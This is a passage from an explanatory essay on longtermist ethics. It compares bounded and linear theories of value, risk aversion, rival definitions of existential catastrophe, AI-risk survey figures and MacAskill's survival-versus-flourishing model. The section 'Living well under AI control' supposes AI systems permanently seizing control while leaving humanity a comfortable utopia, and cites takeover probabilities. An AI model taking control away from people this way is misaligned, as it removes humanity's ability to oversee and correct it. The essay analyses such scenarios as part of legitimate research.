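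One way to avoid this is to apply the limit only to the difference humanity makes. Forethought objects that such a view can prefer an option that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose aliens have created either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. The first option adds 10 units in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. The second adds 20 units if the aliens have created nothing and 1 unit if they have created 10, for a total of 20 or 11. The second option gives the universe better prospects, because equal chances of 20 and 11 are better than equal chances of 20 and 10. But if humanity's contribution x has the value x / (x + 10), the first option is worth 0.5 and the second only about 0.38 on average, so the view prefers the first.

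A view of this kind must also say how good and bad combine. If it totals them separately, with g units of good and b of bad, the value is

V = f(g) − f(b)

On this kind of view, a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars loses half its value if one part in 10²² of it is bad. The same share of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill rightly call this view fussy, but it doesn't support gambling with Common-sense utopia. Their one-in-10²² result assumes that Common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the limit. On this view, it is therefore better than a 10% chance of the best future, unless its small amount of suffering is given enormous weight. The view does support gambling with the vast civilisation that contains one solar system's worth of misery, because that civilisation scores about 50% and a 60% chance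 of a spotless one is better. So showing that most views are fussy is not enough to overrule the intuition about Common-sense utopia.

The easygoing views subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit:

V = f(g − b)

One objection is that adding a single happy solar system can then change a huge, evenly balanced mixture of good and bad from worthless to mostly great. A reader of *how hard to achieve is eutopia* suggested avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off, since one more happy solar system would barely change the average. MacAskill replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a similar view, and agreed that it solves the problem. But the view still has to be limited to the difference humanity makes, and he thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

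Other easygoing views have the same problem because of how they treat terrible futures. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which the solar system supports a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Making this society ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, even though making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it ten times better. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, the worst use of all 10²² stars is more than 10²² times as bad as Common-sense utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of that outcome would make humanity's survival bad on average, at least if aliens would not do something worse with the same stars.

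Limiting how bad a future can be, as well as how good, avoids this. But then adding suffering to a future already near the lower limit makes it almost no worse, so on this view it would be worth taking a high risk of astronomically more suffering for a small chance of a little happiness.

These objections are serious, but so is the objection that a linear view supports trading Common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of something better. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against the intuition mostly by elimination, and every candidate view has implications that most people would reject.

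### Small chances of enormous value

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it always prefers some tiny chance of a good enough outcome to a guarantee, however good the guarantee and however tiny the chance. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill explains how a limit on value prevents this. If a guaranteed outcome B is worth V(B) and nothing can be worth more than Vₘₐₓ, the guarantee is better than any gamble whose chance of success is below

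V(B) / Vₘₐₓ

with nothing otherwise.

Preventing fanaticism creates other problems. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B to be better than C without A being better than C.

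Bounded views are timid. If Common-sense utopia had 99.9% of the greatest possible value, no improvement could justify a 0.2% risk of extinction.

Someone who wants to avoid both extremes can still end up accepting the 10% gamble. Suppose a 10% risk of extinction is worth taking whenever success would mean ten times as many equally happy solar systems. Starting from Common-sense utopia, 22 such steps reach all 10²² stars, with a 0.9²², or just under 10%, chance of success. Anyone who thinks each step is an improvement and accepts transitivity must prefer almost exactly the gamble that Moorhouse and MacAskill found so unattractive to Common-sense utopia. MacAskill's own example has a risk of only 0.1% per step but continues for 50,000 steps, leaving about a two in 10²² chance of success.

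Anyone who rejects the argument has to say at which step ten times as much good stops being worth the risk. Forethought's saturation view gives a reason to stop, because it holds that near-copies of an experience add less and less value, so a world also needs variety. In a toy version with nine types of experience, endless copies of a single being are always worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. On this view, the steps stop being worthwhile when the extra solar systems would contain little except near-copies of what already exists.

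It's less clear that this view would favour a guaranteed Common-sense utopia over the gamble. MacAskill thinks that approaching the limit would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. He also suggests that value grows almost linearly until near-copies become very numerous. Common-sense utopia might therefore cover only a tiny part of what is possible, and a 10% chance of covering nearly all of it could still be better.

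### When we don't know which view is right

Someone unsure whether value has a limit might give each view equal weight and average the results. Forethought does this with three illustrative versions of utilitarianism. One limits neither goodness nor badness, one limits both, and one limits only goodness.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future.

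| | No limits | Both limited | Only goodness limited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |
| Safety-focused option | 0.05009 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.530 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 | −332.7 |

By this method, Common-sense utopia is about as good as a 53% chance of the best future, so the 10% gamble is much worse. The safety-focused option also wins easily, almost entirely because a 10% chance of the worst future contributes −1,000 on the view that limits only goodness. If that 10% were a chance of extinction instead, the upside-focused option would be worth 0.7 on every view. It would then have the higher average, even though both views that limit goodness would still rank the safety-focused option higher.

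The average also gives equal weight to the gap between extinction and the best future on all three views, though nothing in the views requires this. Multiplying every number in one column by 1,000 would leave that view's ranking unchanged but give it far more influence over the average. In the comments on *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, MacAskill called equating the stakes in this way "a big mistake".

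In the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than they had supposed. For someone choosing between two projects that would affect only our solar system, this discovery cuts each project's score by a factor of more than a billion on the view without limits, but might hardly change the scores on a bounded view. The view without limits would then lose almost all its influence over the decision because the universe had turned out to be bigger, although the projects were the same as before. Forethought finds this absurd.

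Moorhouse and MacAskill instead look for values on which pairs of views seem to agree. The worst future should presumably be equally bad on the two views with no limit on badness, and the best future should be equally good on the two views that limit goodness. To satisfy both conditions, we have to multiply the first column by 10,000 and leave the other two unchanged. On the view without limits, the best future is then worth 10,000 and Common-sense utopia is worth 1, close to its value of 0.8 on the other views.

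| What the views agree on | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| The worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pair by pair, as above | 167.5 | 1,667.1 |

The preferred option changes from one row to another, and the numbers are comparable only within a row. Forethought also tried a statistical method that gives each view's values the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. The safety-focused option came out slightly ahead, but that result depends on how much weight each outcome gets when calculating the variance. If the four futures in the table get equal weight, the upside-focused option wins.

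Under the pair-by-pair method, a small suspicion that value has no limit can dominate the decision. Suppose someone is nearly sure that Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 and the best future 1, but gives some credence to the view that the utopia is worth 1 and the best future 10,000. A credence of about 0.07% in the second view is enough to make the 10% gamble better than the utopia.

More extreme views could have even more influence. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a series of views on which the best use of resources is ten, a thousand, a hundred thousand or ten billion times as good as the average of most other uses. If credence in these views falls more slowly than their stakes rise, the most extreme views always dominate, and the average across views may not be finite. The paper takes this as a sign that some ways of comparing theories give too much weight to views with an enormous upside.

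Forethought tentatively concludes that views on which value has no limit should count for more when every option is better than extinction. It also mentions the reply that, before learning what the universe was like, someone with such a view would have wanted the most influence in worlds where far more value was possible, perhaps infinite value. If people with different views could bargain over influence in advance, those with this view might end up with very little in our world.

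### Caution about risk

Common-sense utopia may have another defence, which works even if the best future is vastly better. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) points out that a theory of goodness gives us outcomes to aim for but no rule for choosing when we are unsure what our actions will bring about. People usually choose by maximising expected value. Pettigrew instead uses Lara Buchak's theory, which lets a cautious person give extra weight to the worse outcomes.

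For a gamble with a probability p of an outcome worth u, and nothing otherwise, one version of the theory gives the value

pᵏ × u

If k is 1, this is ordinary expected value, and a higher k means more caution. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who values every new species equally. With k at 1.5, a 10% chance of seeing 100 new species is worth about 3.2 species to her, so she would rather see four for certain.

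Applying this to whole futures requires a measure of goodness that isn't defined by gambles, such as total wellbeing. A score that is defined by gambles already includes any caution about risk, so the formula would count that caution twice. Suppose Common-sense utopia contains 1% as much wellbeing as the best future. Someone with a k of 1.5 would want at least a 4.6% chance of the best future before giving up that utopia, instead of just over 1%.

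That modest protection makes little difference on a linear view. If Common-sense utopia contains one part in 10²² of the wellbeing in the best future, the same person would give it up for about a one in 460 trillion chance of the best future. They would refuse a 10% chance only if their k were above 22. A birdwatcher that cautious would rather see ten species for certain than have a 90% chance of seeing a hundred. Ordinary caution therefore can't explain the intuition about Common-sense utopia unless value also grows more slowly than wellbeing.

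Choosing for other people may call for more caution than choosing for oneself. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. The leader has no time to consult them, but she knows that five would go on and three would go down. If she falls, everyone will be badly injured. Pettigrew thinks she should lead them down, because the preferences of cautious people should count for more when a decision could seriously harm them. A generation that gambled with Common-sense utopia would be taking a risk on behalf of many more people.

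However, caution doesn't always favour human survival. In Pettigrew's main example, a billion years of great happiness has a probability of one in 100,000, and a billion years of equally intense misery has a probability of one in 10 million. By expected value, the happy future matters a hundred times as much as the miserable one. With k at 1.5, the miserable future gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, and money spent on bringing about a peaceful end to humanity does more good than money spent on preventing extinction. Pettigrew leaves open whether we should accept this or reject one of the assumptions. The result can change if art, science and other achievements make the happy future much better than pleasure alone would.

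### Hoping for a gamble and choosing it

In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between hoping for a prospect and choosing it. They do not say that anyone ought to take these gambles, since taking large risks on behalf of other people might be very wrong even when the prospect is better. Suppose a sealed envelope contains the news of whether humanity is heading for Common-sense utopia or for the 10% gamble. Someone with a linear view could hope for the gamble but refuse to press a button that would replace the utopia with it.

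This position is consistent, but it requires accepting that morality involves more than bringing about the best prospects. The strength of the case against pressing the button also depends on when extinction would happen. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes painless extinction in the near term, which would cut short the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. In *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, extinction comes only after a few hundred years, so the gamble need not shorten the life of anyone alive when the button is pressed. An objector could still appeal to people's hopes for their descendants, or to the loss of all later generations. But if the best future would fill every galaxy with happy people, a 10% chance of it would produce far more future lives on average than Common-sense utopia would.

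## How definitions of existential catastrophe classify a good but limited future

Nearly everyone calls sudden human extinction an existential catastrophe, but people disagree about what else the term covers. Someone who refuses to risk Common-sense utopia for a chance at something better may therefore be defending a future that others would call an existential catastrophe.

Suppose humanity settles into Common-sense utopia permanently. For simplicity, assume that extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future 1 and Common-sense utopia 0.05. On a linear view, Common-sense utopia might be worth far less than 0.05, while an easygoing liberal would value it much more highly.

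### Extinction alone

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe that Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Common-sense utopia is not a catastrophe under this definition, because a hundred billion of our descendants are alive in it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like the definition's clarity but think it covers too little. In one of their examples, an inescapable totalitarian regime rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts and kills everyone. The eruption is bad, but the regime's takeover had already done most of the damage.

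*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a survey of possible definitions, adds that the extinction must be premature, because humanity will die out eventually whatever it does. This makes Common-sense utopia harder to classify. If its people never leave the solar system, they will presumably die out with the Sun, while a civilisation that spread to other stars could last far longer. Greaves's example of an extinction that is not premature is one that happens only when the laws of thermodynamics make survival impossible. By that standard, the extinction of the people of Common-sense utopia would be premature.

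Bostrom instead uses "premature" to mean before technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. If Common-sense utopia reached that point and later died with its star, its extinction would not be premature. On either reading, only the extinction itself could be the catastrophe, not the billions of good years before it.

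### Lost potential

Bostrom's 2013 definition covers premature extinction and also "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to intelligent life from Earth. He divides existential catastrophes into four classes:

| Class | What happens to humanity | Does Common-sense utopia belong here? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | It dies out before technological maturity | No |
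| Permanent stagnation | It survives but never reaches maturity | Yes, if its technology stops improving too soon |
| Flawed realisation | It reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Yes, if most of the attainable value is lost for good |
| Subsequent ruination | It reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them | Only if something far better was once in prospect |

Bostrom's category of flawed realisation best fits a good but limited future. He uses "dismally" to mean only that humanity realises a small part of the value it could otherwise have had, so such a future need not be miserable. He gives no figure for "small", though 5% presumably qualifies. One of his examples is a future with "vast numbers of very happy minds" that lacks some other crucial ingredient.

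"Irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw later. Bostrom thinks even long delays matter little, so Common-sense utopia could be an excellent start while its people can still change course. It could become an existential catastrophe once they can't, even if their daily lives stayed the same.

A chart in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and an existential risk must be at least "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. He writes that flawed realisation involves crushing too, but nobody in Common-sense utopia is crushed in any ordinary sense. Their quality of life is low only compared with better lives they might have had, and it isn't low even by that comparison if the missing value consists of people who never exist.

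Bostrom also says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. He is discussing extinction, which some theories of value treat as relatively benign in certain cases. Someone could likewise call Common-sense utopia an existential catastrophe without thinking that the future had gone badly.

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* has a shorter definition, which Greaves quotes: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition, although "destruction" sounds total and a future worth 5% of the best still has some potential. She reports that a note in the book discusses measuring potential either by the value of the best future that remains possible or by the value humanity could expect if it followed the best possible course of action. Both measures allow for a partial loss. By the first, humanity loses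 95% of its potential if it settles permanently into Common-sense utopia, because the value of the best remaining future falls from 1 to 0.05.

### How much potential is left?

Greaves rejects both measures. Her first objection to using the best remaining future is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. The best remaining future would then be as good as before, so by this measure extinction would not have reduced humanity's potential.

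Her less fanciful case resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a regime with a slight chance of escape, except that she sets the chance at about 1%. The best future still possible after the takeover is excellent, yet the takeover looks like exactly the kind of event that "existential catastrophe" should cover.

The same problem affects Common-sense utopia. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its people will one day settle the galaxies and achieve the best feasible future. The best remaining future is then worth 1, so humanity has lost nothing. The expected value has hardly changed:

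0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

A measure that goes from a 95% loss to no loss because of a 1% chance is a poor guide to how much humanity has lost. We could ignore very unlikely futures, but Greaves points out that this already uses probabilities, and expected value is the more natural way to use them.

Ord's other measure assumes that humanity will follow the best possible course. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are bad because we don't expect people to follow that course. A dictatorship looks far less threatening if we assume that everyone in it, including the dictator, will act as well as possible.

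Common-sense utopia raises this problem without a dictator. Its people might be able to choose a different future at any time but never want to. Their potential is intact if it is measured by the best course open to them, but most of it may be gone if it is measured by expected value. Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer, because it depends on whether a free people's settled preference is a flaw that could feasibly be corrected.

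### A loss for optimists, a gain for pessimists

Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead define an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which avoids these difficulties. Greaves prefers a version that requires the loss to be permanent. This rules out cases such as one where a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal.

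She measures the loss as a fraction of what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately and painlessly. If the expected value of the future was E before humanity settled into Common-sense utopia, and extinction is worth 0, the fraction lost is

(E − 0.05) / E

Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%. The result then depends on what people expected beforehand:

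| Expected value beforehand | Effect of settling into Common-sense utopia | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% loss | Catastrophe at the 50% threshold, borderline at the 90% threshold |
| 0.08 | 37.5% loss | Not a catastrophe at either threshold |
| 0.02 | 150% gain | Eucatastrophe |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event an existential eucatastrophe if it leaves the future with much more expected value than before, and they give the origin of life as a probable example. They took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Greaves requires the gain to be at least comparable to the existing expected value, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 qualifies.

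At the 50% threshold, settling into Common-sense utopia is a catastrophe for anyone who expected more than 0.1. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore disagree about whether the same future is a catastrophe, even if they agree about how everyone in it lives and how it compares with the best. The middle row uses the 0.08 that follows from MacAskill's illustrative figures.

Making the world safer can also change the classification. Suppose that futures in which humanity survives are worth 0.5 on average. If humanity has only a 4% chance of surviving, the expected value is 0.02 and Common-sense utopia is a eucatastrophe. If people then remove all the danger, the expected value rises to 0.5, and settling into the same utopia becomes a 90% loss. The two classifications are consistent because the definition concerns how much an event changes humanity's prospects.

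Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on which probabilities we use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, so the optimist and the pessimist can't both be right. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, which depend on the evidence someone has, and accepts that an event may be a catastrophe relative to one person's evidence and not another's. A historian born in Common-sense utopia already knows where humanity ended up, so for her the settlement causes no further loss. Greaves considers the reply that it can still have been a catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it happened.

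Another definition uses the value humanity actually loses instead of the expected loss. If Common-sense utopia looked permanent but its people set out for the stars after ten thousand years, there would have been no catastrophe under this definition. Under the expected-value definition, there would have been a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. Greaves thinks the definition based on actual value is reasonable but has an awkward consequence. Helping someone across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it changed which people were later born and one of them became a permanent world dictator.

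### Which event was the catastrophe?

People can also confuse a loss of expected value with bad news. In Greaves's example, a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow. People lose hope when they later find this out, but the damage happened at the takeover.

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the founders of Common-sense utopia secretly made it impossible for anyone to leave. The future is worth 0.05 if the founders did this and 0.5 if they didn't, so its expected value is 0.455. If people then find convincing evidence that they can't leave, the expected value falls to about 0.05. That is a loss of 89%, so the discovery itself would look like an existential catastrophe.

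Greaves avoids this with counterfactual imaging, which works out what would follow if an event happened while holding fixed whatever the event could not have caused. Finding evidence of a lock does not create one, so in the 90% of cases without a lock, there is still no lock and the evidence is misleading. The expected value stays at 0.455, and the catastrophe is whatever the founders did.

Bostrom's definition measures loss against the most optimistic potential humanity could reach. Under this definition, Cotton-Barratt and Ord write, "failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe", even if no particular event causes the failure. They find it more natural to think about events than non-events. If life never begins on a planet where it might have, they would call this a missed eucatastrophe, not a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

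A simple model in Greaves's paper shows when missing the best feasible future counts as a large loss. Suppose the only two possibilities are that future, with a value of 1, and Common-sense utopia, with a value of 0.05. If they are equally likely, the expected value is 0.525, and the outcome will be either 90% above or 90% below it. If the best future has only a 1% chance, the expected value is 0.0595. Ending up in Common-sense utopia then loses 16% of the expected value, which is too little to be a catastrophe, although reaching the best future would still be a eucatastrophe.

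Greaves also distinguishes between founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet, which is an event, and never founding one, which is not. An event that made such a settlement much less likely could still count as a catastrophe. If humanity reached Common-sense utopia by signing an unbreakable treaty against leaving the solar system, the signing would qualify if expectations had been high enough. If people instead gradually lost interest in leaving, and the expected value fell by 1% a year, it would drop from 0.5 to about 0.05 in 230 years without a large loss in any single year. One definition Greaves discusses compares the objective chances at two dates, so it could classify the whole period as a catastrophe.

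### Fixed thresholds

A definition by the philosopher Martin Peterson makes both expectations and missed alternatives irrelevant. As reported by Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, Peterson's simplest proposal is that an outcome o is catastrophic if its utility is at or below some threshold n:

u(o) ≤ n

This is close to the absolute measure. If the threshold is the value the present world would have if it continued, Common-sense utopia is well above it, whatever else humanity could have done. As with satisficing, the threshold has to be a fixed amount of value rather than a share of the best feasible future.

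Peterson also considers measuring how far an outcome falls short of either the best possible outcome or the highest expected utility available. Suppose the best possible outcome has a value of 1, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.05, and the best option available to humanity was a gamble with an expected value of 0.5. Common-sense utopia then falls 0.95 short of the best outcome but only 0.45 short of the gamble. If a shortfall of 0.5 or more counts as catastrophic, common-sense utopia is a catastrophe by the first measure but not by the second.

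Any fixed line is somewhat arbitrary. Stefánsson points out that an outcome exactly on Peterson's line would stop being catastrophic if it were even slightly better. He also discusses a definition by Richard Posner that requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems to break with everything before it.

Posner's definition is closer to how people ordinarily use the word "catastrophe". A regional governor used it for the Kaprun train accident in Austria, which killed 155 people. Few people would use it for 552 deaths on Austria's roads over a year. Settling for Common-sense utopia would kill nobody, and there might be no particular day on which anything went wrong. This may be part of why "catastrophe" sounds like the wrong word for it, even to someone who thinks it would be an enormous loss.

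### Living well under AI control

The definitions also disagree about a future in which AI systems take control but people go on living well, which some researchers consider a real possibility. Suppose AI systems permanently control nearly everything but leave humanity a Common-sense utopia around the Sun. Humanity survives, but this future's value depends heavily on what happens around the other stars.

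If the AI systems feel nothing and use the galaxies for something worthless, the future is still worth 0.05. If they are conscious and flourish, they might add 0.6, for a total of 0.65. Human lives could be identical in both cases. For someone who expected a value of 0.5, the first future is a 90% loss and the second is a 30% gain.

Bostrom and Greaves both use "humanity" broadly enough to include successors of this kind. Greaves writes that even AI systems with no feelings need not cause a catastrophe if they create many other beings who live well. On these definitions, losing control is not in itself a catastrophe, although someone who values human self-government for its own sake would rate both futures lower.

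In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published separate guesses for several outcomes that people often combine as "doom". As *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* shows, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. He put the chance that most humans die for other AI-related reasons, such as a more destructive war, at 9%.

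His broadest category was that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave this 46%, made up of 22% for takeover, 9% for other mass deaths, and 15% for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. The category includes every takeover, although roughly half of the takeover probability is for cases in which most people do not soon die. The figures do not measure how well the survivors would live.

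A reader's comment on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* objected to dividing futures into good ones and irreversibly messed-up ones. The commenter imagined a dictatorship in which AI keeps a single immortal human in power. That future would clearly not be going well, but whether it was beyond repair would depend on the dictator's psychology. This case is easier to assess using expected value, which doesn't require deciding whether the future is beyond repair.

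### What survey respondents could mean

Surveys of AI researchers combine outcomes in a similar way. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five outcomes for humanity: extremely good (such as a rapid rise in flourishing), mildly good, neutral, mildly bad and extremely bad (such as extinction).

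The median answer was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. Common-sense utopia seems to count as extremely good, because its people flourish. But somebody with a linear view might think it nearly as great a loss as extinction and classify it as extremely bad. The examples suggest that most participants would classify it as extremely good, though the question included no instruction on whether to compare each outcome with the present or with what humanity could have achieved.

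Participants also answered one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A comfortable life under AI control would be permanent disempowerment, but it is unclear whether it would be severe enough to be comparable to extinction. A participant could reasonably rate such a future as extremely good in one answer and count it alongside extinction in another.

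Grace and colleagues think the similar answers to the two sets of questions might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind were extinction or comparable disempowerment. The averages are further apart, at 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% for the most widely asked version of the extinction question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026). Some participants may have imagined disempowerment that was not extremely bad, but differences in wording could also explain the gap.

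The Harvard survey reused the combined category with slightly different wording. Its audience gave an average of 50.5% before the event, but they had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what researchers think. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, ran another in 2024. Its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon".

Other forecasters use a fixed threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked in 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance. The threshold is far too low for an existential catastrophe, but what would count is much clearer. A peaceful transition to a comfortable but limited future would not count, however much potential humanity lost.

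### Arguments about the name

Greaves has some sympathy for the objection that "existential" is the wrong word for events that don't threaten anyone's existence. She thinks the broader idea would ideally have a different name, but notes the possible reply that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call "existential risk" jargon and recommend "extinction risk" wherever that term is sufficient.

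Other critics think the whole category distracts from more immediate problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the AI Impacts questions and described concerns that speculation about the far future draws attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to labour rights. The objection about distraction would apply even if everyone agreed on a definition.

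A purely factual definition might help people with different values talk about the same events. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested this to her, but she doubts it would resolve much. If "existential catastrophe" included any permanent failure to settle other galaxies, an easygoing liberal and someone with a linear view could agree that Common-sense utopia was one but disagree about whether it was bad. If the term meant a loss about as bad as extinction, they would agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about whether Common-sense utopia was one. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either definition.

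The confusion also affects discussions of what to do. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* for its Existential Choices Debate Week, one participant called existential risk work very specific and niche, and thought that improving futures in which humanity survives could include foreign aid and better government. Another replied that improving those futures is itself a way of reducing existential risk.

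## What each measure implies for priorities

To choose between work on survival and work on the quality of the future, people need some idea of how much each could achieve, however they define an existential catastrophe.

In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell write the expected value of the long-term future as a product:

EV ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability that nothing this century locks humanity into a future of almost no value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a future, on a scale where a best feasible future is worth 1. The model assumes that nobody today can change the chance of surviving later centuries.

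If humanity removed all the risk this century, the value of the future would rise from SF to F, a gain of F(1 − S). If every surviving future were instead as good as the best feasible one, the value would rise from SF to S, a gain of S(1 − F). Dividing the second gain by the first gives

S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F]

With MacAskill's illustrative figures of 0.8 for S and 0.1 for F, raising F to 1 gains 0.72, which is 36 times the 0.02 gained by raising S to 1. The first four rows of this table use figures from his essays, and the last two are added for comparison.

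| S | F | Gain from perfecting S | Gain from perfecting F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. In a reply to a critic in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill pointed out that if F is 10%, existential risk this century only has to be below 90% for Flourishing to be the larger problem. He added that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. At a risk of 80%, the ratio is only 2.25.

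### Why "very good" is not enough

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will reach Common-sense utopia, worth 1,000 arbitrary units. Removing the risk then gains 200 units on average. If the best feasible future is worth 1,250 units, reaching it instead of Common-sense utopia also gains 200 on average, so the two problems are equally large. If the best feasible future is worth 10 million, reaching it gains about 8 million on average, 40,000 times as much as removing the risk.

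Common-sense utopia is equally wonderful in both cases, so calling it "very good" doesn't help us choose between working on survival and working on quality. For that, we need to know how close it comes to the best feasible future. If it is worth 80% of the best, then with these odds of survival, there is as much to gain from one as from the other. Learning that the future will be a thousand times better than anyone thought wouldn't change this comparison if the best feasible future is also a thousand times better.

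One can do this calculation in units of wellbeing instead of percentages, but it still requires an estimate of the best feasible future. The absolute measure leads to a different priority only if it comes with a fixed standard for "good enough". Someone who thinks Common-sense utopia meets that standard, and that nothing above it matters, should work only on survival.

The ratios also compare two complete successes that are not equally realistic. Perfecting F would make the average surviving future as good as one that people now expect only once in ten thousand tries. With S at 0.8, doubling F from 10% to 20% would gain 0.08, which is four times the gain from removing all existential risk, not 36 times. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would gain as much as removing all the risk. The ratio of 36 compares the most that could be gained in principle, but a funder needs to know how much the next million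 dollars would gain.

The division between S and F also causes problems. On a linear view, Common-sense utopia scores so close to zero that settling there permanently would count as failing to survive, even though a hundred billion happy people would be alive. In *Supplement*, a repost of the paper with its footnotes, MacAskill (2026) accepts that the division can be unintuitive, since some AI takeovers and human coups lower S while others lower F. Risks of astronomical suffering fall under F, so work on F includes preventing terrible futures as well as improving good ones.

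### Which worlds get saved

A world that needs saving may be worse than average in other ways. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. Suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The chance that they live in the badly run world is

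0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%

The future they have saved is therefore worth only 1.9% of the best on average, about a fifth of the 10% they might have assumed. (The true discount is slightly larger. F is an average over worlds that survive, and more of those are well run, so in this example F is really about 12%.)

A saved world may also face more danger later, because most preventable catastrophes occur in worlds where the risk is high every year. But more dangerous worlds could also have more to gain. If the same hardware can in principle produce far more intelligence than it does now, an AI takeover is more likely, but so is a future with far more value to gain. Forethought thinks the more pessimistic argument is stronger but admits that this is debatable.

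### Maxipok and the two clusters

Anyone who follows Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, works only on S. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, for total utilitarians with no special aversion to risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against a precise version of the rule. According to this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that does nearly the most good overall also does nearly the most good by reducing existential risk.

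MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if somebody simply wastes the time or money they could have used, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. Let P′ and K′ be the same quantities if they act. The action then changes expected value by

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact.

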